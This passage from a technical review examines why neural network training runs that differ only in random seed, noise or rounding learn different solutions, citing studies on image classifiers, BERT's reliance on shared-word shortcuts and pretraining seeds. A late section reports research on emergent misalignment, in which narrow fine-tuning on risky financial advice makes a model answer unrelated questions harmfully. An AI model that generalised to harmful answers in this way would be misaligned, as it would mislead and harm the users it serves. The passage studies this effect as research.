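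They then designed a fine-tuning method that creates a barrier and encourages the network to ignore the box. They first trained the network on data in which 60% of images had boxes, then applied the method using 2,500 images without boxes. Accuracy on images with randomly placed boxes reached 73%, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. The method required new data, so these results do not show that noise alone could move a network between tied cues. Related work on language tasks also links missing straight connections between networks to different ways of generalizing.

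### Whether drift would follow a curved path

Label noise moves the weights along a zero-loss path only where the Hessian trace falls, so the existence of such a path does not guarantee that drift will follow it. In the squared model with amplitudes of 2 and 1, the trace falls all the way from the stronger cue to the weaker one, so drift can switch a run from the stronger cue to the weaker. In the model with powers of 3/2, a zero-loss path also joins the two cues, but the trace peaks halfway along it, so a run that starts near one cue returns to that cue.

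Trained image classifiers seem to resemble the model with powers of 3/2. Di Carlo and colleagues trained several Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and used Draxler and colleagues' method to find curved paths between them. The loss along these paths was no higher than at the ends, and often lower, but the Hessian trace and the sharpness both rose steeply away from the ends.

The researchers then placed a network partway along a path and let SGD move it, returning the weights to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. The network moved back to the nearer end, even where this slightly increased the loss. Returning the weights to the path after every step would have removed this effect, which depends on fluctuations that build up over several steps. Smaller batches, larger learning rates, Adam and momentum each made the network move back faster.

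Di Carlo and colleagues call such a rise in curvature an entropic barrier. Even a modest rise can be a large obstacle if it affects many directions. Under isotropic noise, the time spent at a position on the valley floor is proportional to the product of 1/√h over all the steep directions, where h is the curvature in each direction. If the curvature doubles in 30 directions, the weights spend about 1/33,000 as much time there as on an equally long stretch near the ends of the valley. A loss barrier with a height of about 10 times the temperature would have a similar effect. Unlike a loss barrier, an entropic barrier does not become easier to cross at a higher temperature, because the temperature cancels from the ratio of the times.

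Curvature can also rise in the middle of a straight low-loss line. Di Carlo and colleagues found this between networks that shared the early part of training and then saw the data in different orders, even when little or no loss barrier remained between them.

These results make it unlikely that drift would carry a network from one end of such a path to the other, but they do not rule out a different route. Many low-loss paths can connect two networks, and Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their search methods may favour some over others. The search lowers the loss without directly lowering the curvature, so it could miss a flatter path. When the researchers stopped returning the weights to the path, SGD moved away from it in other directions. They did not establish where a much longer run would end.

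The experiment also did not compare which cues the networks used. Measuring the Hessian trace along Lubana and colleagues' curves would address the question more directly. If the trace fell steadily from the box-reliant network to the other, label noise could move the network along the curve and reverse the choice. If the trace instead rose when moving away from either network, label noise would keep each one relying on the cue it had already learned.

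## What makes two training runs differ

Noise late in training rarely carries a network across a barrier, so runs that end in separate basins usually diverge earlier. Gradient noise, different initial weights or rounding errors could each cause the split. The crossing test from the first section can distinguish these causes by varying one random factor, holding the others fixed and checking whether the runs still end in separate basins. Several groups have run versions of this test, mostly on image classifiers. They measured barriers and predictions, which are less informative about a tie than each cue's share would be.

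### Copying a network partway through training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested gradient noise by itself. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and random augmentations. They counted the network as stable if the error barrier on the straight line between the two final networks was below two percentage points.

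Among networks copied before training began, only a small one for handwritten digits was stable. For the others, error along the line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, although both copies had started from identical weights. Gradient noise alone can therefore separate runs. But all the networks became stable fairly early in training.

| Network | Dataset | Stable after this much training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
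|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |

These figures are for test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the copying points tried.

Copies made later also have less time to move apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run with a restarted learning-rate schedule. The results were the same.

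Two networks in the same basin can still differ a great deal. Copies of ResNet-20 made after 3% of training ended up separated by more than half the distance the network travels in a whole run. They also disagreed on roughly as many images as copies made at the start did. Disagreement fell with increasing stability only in heavily pruned networks, which had most of their weights removed. In a ResNet-20 with 16.8% of its weights left, it fell from about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images to about 350.

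A network could therefore reach its final basin before training has selected one of the equal-loss solutions within it. In the weighted-sum model, for example, this test would show no barrier between any two shares.

### Tiny differences under identical noise

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. To keep the noise fixed, they used the same data order and augmentation for both copies, and deterministic arithmetic. At a chosen point in training, they slightly changed the weights of one copy. Without this change, the two copies finished training with identical weights.

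At the start of training, a change 0.01% the size of the initial weights reliably led to a large loss barrier between the final networks, and changing a single weight was also enough. The 0.01% change led to a much smaller barrier when made 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000. Halfway through, only a change about 10% the size of the initial weights led to any barrier.

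Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. Training was less sensitive with larger batches, a wider and shallower network, or a learning rate that rose more slowly at the start. Adam and weight decay made it more sensitive. Combining the wider network with the slower rise in learning rate still did not remove the barriers.

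A tiny change can have a large effect because training amplifies it. In the u·v·x model, the point u = v = 0 is a saddle. Near it, with η = 0.1 and equal weights, each step multiplies both weights by about 1.1. A run that starts at u = v = 10⁻¹⁰ comes close to the solution u = v = 1 after about 250 steps, while a run that starts at u = v = −10⁻¹⁰ goes to u = v = −1. A run that starts at u = v = 10⁻⁴, a million times farther from the saddle, comes close to u = v = 1 only about 145 steps sooner, so the size of a disturbance mainly affects how soon the runs separate.

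Real networks do not follow this simple picture throughout training. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, but they did not determine the mechanism.

### Comparing the sources one at a time

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) compared several sources of randomness by training a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. They did 100 runs for each source, with all the other sources fixed. In the table, disagreement is the average percentage of test images that two networks classify differently.

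| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, had nearly the same effect as redrawing all the initial weights. In one example, the original and altered networks had accuracies of 31% and 41% after three epochs, and 90.0% and 90.1% at the end of training. With a small language model, pairs of runs disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when all their initial weights differed and on 17.7% when only one weight differed, by a single bit.

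A one-bit change did not alter any of the linear classifiers' test predictions, but adding one hidden layer was enough to make the final accuracy vary.

Summers and Dinneen also kept runs identical for the first 50 epochs and let them differ only afterwards. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. This result and the finding that sensitivity fades quickly can both hold, because that finding used barriers to test whether two runs ended in separate basins, while accuracy depends on thousands of individual predictions, many of which can still change within a basin. Frankle and colleagues similarly found that the level of disagreement between runs stayed steady no matter when in training the network was copied.

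### Why removing minibatch noise is not enough

Minibatch noise is thus one of several triggers. In some networks, rounding errors can make identical neurons differ but minibatch noise cannot. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, 2020) describes an image classifier in which almost all the weights start at zero and all the neurons in a layer compute the same feature. These neurons receive the same gradient from every batch, so changing the data order cannot make them differ.

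With deterministic arithmetic, the network reached only 24.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the processor's usual rounding differences, it reached 95.37%, compared with 95.40% from random initial weights. Dropout on 1% of the units also made the neurons differ and gave 95.46%. The network needed some such disturbance, but rounding errors worked about as well as dropout or random initial weights. The neurons were interchangeable, so it did not matter which one learned which feature.

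Giving every run the same gradient noise doesn't always make the runs agree either. In the first row of the table above, the networks saw the same batches in the same order and still disagreed on 10.7% of the images. Full-batch training removes minibatch noise, but it can still be sensitive to small differences between runs. In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) used full-batch gradient descent to train an 83-parameter network to identify three species of iris. They compared runs from slightly different initial weights and found hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour, depending on the learning rate.

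Fixing the initial weights, every random draw and the order of every addition makes training runs identical. But which of two equal-loss cues the network learns is still arbitrary if a different seed, or even a change in one bit, would have led it to the other.

### Which differences matter

Jordan argued that most variation between runs is harmless on data like the training set. A run's mistakes on different images are almost independent of each other, so one network's higher test score is largely luck with that particular test set. On a much larger test set from the same source, most of the difference would disappear.

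The figures from Summers and Dinneen fit this argument. If a fraction q of runs classifies an image correctly, two runs differ on whether they get it right with probability 2q(1 − q), while that image contributes q(1 − q) to the variance of the number of correct answers. A disagreement rate of 10.7% therefore implies a standard deviation of at most

√(0.107 / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.0023,

or 0.23 percentage points, if mistakes on different images are independent. The measured value was 0.26, with an uncertainty of 0.02. Independent mistakes could therefore account for most of the spread in accuracy.

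This reassurance does not apply to images on which tied cues conflict. A network that relies on the background misclassifies cows on sand for the same reason every time, so its mistakes are not independent. If half the runs rely on the background and half on the animal, the first half will score near 0% on such images and the second half near 100%, no matter how many images the test contains.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found a split of this kind. They started with image networks that had already learned to match images with captions through a method called CLIP. They fine-tuned these networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical, then tested them on other kinds of object.

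One group of five Vision Transformers learned the task from pairs of random closed outlines. Four of the five reached nearly 100% accuracy on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, while the fifth did substantially worse on all three. The median accuracies of 97.7%, 99.1% and 96.7% don't reflect the fifth network's lower scores. A group of five ResNet-50 networks learned the task from handwritten characters. Three scored above 80% on all the other kinds of object, and two did substantially worse on all of them.

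According to Tartaglini and colleagues, only the order of the data varied between these runs, because they all started from the same pretrained weights. Their explanation holds only if the small classifier they added on top of each network also started from the same weights. It also ignores rounding, which might have been enough by itself to make the runs differ. Five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. But they do show that runs can differ greatly on unfamiliar data even when they all start from the same pretrained weights.

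### Coin tosses and steady pushes

In the model with cubed weights and two equal cues, the effect of a disturbance depends on its timing. Suppose both weights start at 0.01 and the model trains by full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.01. Each small step lowers 1/u₁ and 1/u₂ by almost the same amount, so the difference between them stays nearly constant. Adding 0.0001 to u₁ once changes this difference most when the weights are small.

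| When the disturbance occurs | Size of each weight | Final share of the first cue |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| After about 1,700 steps | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| After about 3,000 steps | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| After the model fits the labels | 0.79 | 0.5001 |

Subtracting 0.0001 at the start would instead give the first cue a share of about 0.12. The random sign of an early disturbance can therefore determine which cue gets the larger share.

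Label noise after the fit makes runs more alike, because it pushes every run toward an even split. With σ = 1, it lowers a share of 0.88 to 0.6 in about 3,400 steps and raises a share of 0.12 to 0.4 in about the same time. Random disturbances decide the outcome while training amplifies small differences between runs, but once training shrinks those differences, persistent noise can bring the runs together.

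In the image classifiers, training amplifies small differences most at the beginning. The smallest disturbances lose most of their effect within the first 0.5% of training, and ordinary gradient noise stops sending runs into different basins after 1.5–20%. Noise is more likely to exert a steady push later, when the network nearly fits its data. This requires persistent noise and, when the learning rate η is small, on the order of 1/η² steps.

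The timing of noise is only a rough guide to whether it makes runs differ. Early noise can push all runs the same way if the cues differ. In Li, Wei and Ma's experiments, for example, a large initial learning rate delayed the use of the patch. Noise late in training can push runs toward different solutions if the penalty is concave, as it is with weights raised to the power 3/2.

Fine-tuning also complicates the division of training into early and late. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained image networks were generally much less sensitive to disturbances than networks with random initial weights. But the runs in the same-different study started from pretrained weights and still fell into two groups.

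## Fine-tuned language models that differ only in their seed

Each group in the same-different experiment had only five networks. Experiments on language models have used many more. Most of these experiments start every run from the same pretrained weights, so the runs can diverge only during fine-tuning.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

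In MNLI, when the second sentence of a pair contains only words from the first, the first usually implies the second. A model can therefore do well by checking for shared words instead of working out the grammar. HANS, a separate test set, includes pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "The pilot thanked the nurse" does not imply "The nurse thanked the pilot", although both sentences use the same words.

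All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, but they differed widely on HANS. The table covers five kinds of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. A model that relied only on shared words would score 0% on these pairs, and one that guessed randomly would score 50%.

| Grammatical feature of the pair | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
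|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The seed strongly affected how often a model used the shortcut on four of the five kinds of sentence. It made almost no difference on passive sentences, where nearly every answer followed the shortcut in every run.

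Jordan's argument about harmless variation fits the MNLI scores but not the HANS scores. Any two models disagreed, on average, on 6.9% of the 9,815 MNLI examples. If mistakes on different examples were independent, the standard deviation would be at most about 0.19 percentage points, and the typical range over 100 runs would be about 0.9 points. The actual range was 1.2 points. On a test of 1,000 HANS pairs, independent mistakes would give a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, roughly a tenth of the standard deviations measured for the first four kinds.

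The two cues do not always predict the same label in MNLI. Some sentence pairs share most of their words without the first sentence implying the second, and McCoy and colleagues found such pairs among the 526 examples that all 100 models got wrong. They suggest that the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so the initial weights and data order easily determine which one the model ends up in.

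They also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to an exact tie, because its artificial training data fitted two rules equally well. Across 100 training runs for each of six network architectures, some architectures consistently learned the same rule, while others varied considerably between runs. The architecture can therefore affect which rule a network learns when the data fit both.

### Initial weights and data order

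McCoy and colleagues changed the initial weights and data order together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. Dodge and colleagues varied them independently in a grid of runs, which does separate the effects, but they measured accuracy only on examples similar to the training data. They used a larger version of BERT with 340 million weights, of which only the 2,048 in the final layer started at random. Besides the three grids of 625 runs, they ran a grid of 225 on a fourth task, SST.

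The table gives the standard deviation of scores across all runs and the average standard deviation among runs that shared one random factor. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Training examples | All runs | Same initial weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| RTE (implication) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
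| SST (film reviews) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Fixing either the initial weights or the data order barely reduced the variation. If the two factors added separate amounts to the score, the variances in the last two columns would sum to the total variance. For RTE they sum to about 88, almost twice the total of 48. Most of the variation must therefore come from how particular initial weights combine with a particular data order, or from randomness that neither seed controlled.

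Some initial weights did better on average. One set ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on SST. If rankings on different tasks were unrelated, the chance that at least one set would reach the top three on all four would be about 0.5%. Some weights may have done better partly because they avoided failed runs, since some models on the three small tasks did little better than always guessing the most common label. Failed runs also widen the spread in scores, but they are different from training choosing between two successful strategies.

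### Models in separate groups

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared the weights of the five models from McCoy and colleagues that did best on HANS pairs with shared words and the five that did worst. The loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two models in the same set, but usually rose between models from different sets. A standard method for aligning neurons left their order unchanged, so a simple difference in neuron order probably does not explain these rises in loss.

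For each pair of models, the researchers then measured the largest rise in loss along any part of the line between them, and used these measurements to sort the models into two groups. A model's group predicted how well it did on the shared-word pairs.

Neither group handled grammar correctly in every case. Models in the larger group relied less on shared words than those in the smaller group, but were more likely to treat any complete clause from the first sentence as true. For example, they might infer from "Unless the pilot slept, the nurse left" that the pilot slept. The two groups therefore seem to have learned different shortcuts.

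Juneja and colleagues found similar groups among models fine-tuned on QQP, a dataset for recognizing paraphrased questions. The groups differed in how well they handled questions with rearranged words.

The groups are imperfect examples of equal-loss solutions because their MNLI accuracies also differed somewhat. The division between them is also gradual, since models near the boundary behaved a little more like those in the other group. Even so, fine-tuning from identical pretrained weights can end in separate basins, and a model's basin is related to the strategy it uses on unfamiliar sentences.

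### Repeating the pretraining

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all their models from a single pretraining run and conjectured that repeating the pretraining might make the results vary even more. Yang and Park (2026) studied this source of variation in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using Transformers small enough to pretrain 278 times.

The pretraining data contained statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave the cities' coordinates. Fine-tuning then taught the models to find the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test combined cities from both regions. A model could fit the fine-tuning data with a separate internal map for each region, but it needed a single map to do well on the test.

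The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but the highest test accuracy each model reached during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park counted only accuracies above 20.5% as evidence that a model could relate the two regions, and 216 of the 278 runs did not reach that level. Only 15 reached 30%, and two of those were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss.

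To check whether small differences in loss mattered, the researchers also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%.

The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 data orders each:

- Two strong models always scored between 31% and 45%.
- Two weak models never exceeded 10%.
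- Three borderline models ranged from 9% to 35%, and each scored on both sides of the 20.5% threshold.

They chose these seven to cover the full range of results, but in a random sample of 43 pretrained models with ten fine-tuning runs each, the pretraining seed still accounted for about 74% of the variance.

This seems to conflict with the results for BERT, where changing only the fine-tuning seed caused large differences. One possible explanation is that BERT resembles the borderline models. Its pretrained representations might support both grammar and the shared-word shortcut, so small differences during fine-tuning determine which one it uses. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

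### No lucky initial weights

The pretraining seed controlled both the initial weights and the data order. To separate their effects, Yang and Park took ten seeds and paired each set of initial weights with every data order, then pretrained and fine-tuned the 90 new combinations.

Neither the initial weights nor the data order predicted the result by itself. The best original run reached about 41%, but its initial weights averaged 15% with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with the other initial weights. Two of the new combinations exceeded 30%, and each did better than both of the original runs it drew from.

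Dodge and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments showed a similar pattern, in which the combination also mattered more than either factor alone. But Yang and Park trained each combination only once, so rounding or other uncontrolled differences could explain some of the apparent interaction.

Other experiments link the outcome to the model's internal map. Supplying the cities' true coordinates to the network throughout training raised average test accuracy from 17% to 90%, while supplying the same coordinates in shuffled order left it at 17%.

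They also trained two weak models to match the internal activations of a strong one, both before and during fine-tuning. This raised the weak models' test accuracy from below 10% to about 27–28%. Training them to match the strong model's outputs did not help, even though it made the models' predictions more alike. So two models can agree closely on familiar data and still differ in what they learn from fine-tuning.

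### Pretraining seeds in Pythia

Yang and Park also tested Pythia, a family of public language models that includes ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights. They invented 400 people, along with cities and countries, and taught the models which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. The fine-tuning data also included questions about which country a person lived in, for only 240 of the people. They then tested the models on the same question for the other 160, which required combining a person's city with that city's country.

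With one fine-tuning run for each pretraining seed, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% for the smaller models and from 30% to 54% for the larger ones, compared with 5% for chance.

Matching internal activations helped here too. The weakest small model averaged 22% after ordinary fine-tuning. Making its tenth layer match that of a strong model raised the average to 40%, while keeping the layer close to its own pretrained state raised it to 26%.

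However, the ranking of seeds depends partly on the fine-tuning method. One of the larger pretrained models had the highest score, 48%, when the researchers limited how quickly its internal activations could change, but only 30% under ordinary fine-tuning.

### Other tasks and larger models

Average accuracy on one standard test is a poor guide to the effect of seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.24 points, but two models trained with different seeds still gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

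The spread was much larger on some tasks. RTE appeared twice because it belongs to two collections of tests. Accuracy averaged 70% on one version, with a standard deviation of 18 points, and 84% on the other. Two failed runs at 47% and three successful ones at 84.5% would produce almost exactly the first version's figures, so the large spread may come from failed runs, as on Dodge and colleagues' small tasks.

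In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models, OPT with up to 30 billion weights and OLMo2 with up to 32 billion, on 128 examples from MNLI or a similar dataset, SNLI. They ran each setting three times. The table gives the mean accuracy and spread for the largest models trained on SNLI.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
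| SNLI | 96.1% ± 0.1 | 98.0% ± 0.1 |
| MNLI | 86.0% ± 3.9 | 84.1% ± 5.1 |
| HANS | 58.8% ± 5.6 | 66.7% ± 2.7 |

The models again differed much more on unfamiliar tests than on the familiar one. These figures are averages over all of HANS, including pairs for which the shared-word shortcut gives the right answer, so they can't be compared directly with the ranges for BERT.

Boglioni and colleagues compared seven unfamiliar test sets for each training dataset. After they accounted for accuracy on the familiar task, higher accuracy on one of these sets went with higher accuracy on another for some models and lower accuracy for others. We therefore can't tell from HANS alone whether two runs have learned the same general strategy. When training stops may matter too, because OPT's accuracy on unfamiliar tests rose and fell unpredictably during fine-tuning, although OLMo2's did not.

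### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning, for example on risky financial advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. A model that gave bad advice only about money would also fit the training data, so this is another case in which different general behaviours can fit the same examples.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The learning rate fell smoothly in some runs and repeatedly rose and fell in others. They then searched for pairs of runs where the run with the lower training loss also gave less harmful or better aligned answers to other questions.

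On a set of 24 questions, the largest difference between two models that differed only in their seed was 16–17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 or more questions, it was about 1.5–4 points. The researchers concluded that the schedules had not produced a clearly better-behaved solution at a similar or lower loss. Misalignment tended to increase as the training loss fell.

The shrinking difference suggests that the runs varied on particular questions, but that these variations mostly cancelled out over a larger set. If the schedules had led some runs to confine the bad advice to finance, a large difference should have remained. But the experiment compared schedules, so it does not measure how much the results would vary between seeds at one schedule. It also used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model.

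*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Results could therefore vary between experiments with slightly different datasets, even if seeds had little effect in each experiment.

### Can other training settings narrow the spread?

The experiments on BERT and the 278 small Transformers do not show whether larger learning rates or smaller batches make runs agree more closely, because each experiment compared seeds at only one learning rate and batch size. The slow drift caused by noise probably had too little time to matter even in Dodge and colleagues' longest runs, which took about 12,600 steps, far fewer than the 1/η² value of 2.5 billion.

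Some evidence suggests that longer training does not reliably make runs more alike. When Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models through fine-tuning, some models near the boundary between the two groups moved toward the group that generalized better, while models closer to the centre of either group became more firmly part of it.

Yang and Park found that differences also persisted during pretraining. A model's accuracy when fine-tuned from the matched-loss point correlated at 0.84 with its accuracy when fine-tuned from the end of pretraining, so the ranking of the seeds had largely formed by the time the models reached that loss.

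It is unclear whether an optimizer designed to find flatter solutions would help. Juneja and colleagues found that sharpness poorly predicted which strategy a BERT model used, so such an optimizer would not obviously favour one group over the other. However, their models all came from ordinary fine-tuning, and an optimizer that avoided sharp regions from the start might reach different solutions.

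A direct test would need many more runs than most seed studies use. With five runs at each of two learning rates, a standard statistical test would detect a difference only if the standard deviation of the scores at one rate were about three times that at the other. With 100 runs at each, it would detect a difference of a little over 20%. Both figures assume roughly normally distributed scores.

A smaller spread would not necessarily be better, since McCoy and colleagues' models agreed closely on passive sentences only because they all used the shortcut.
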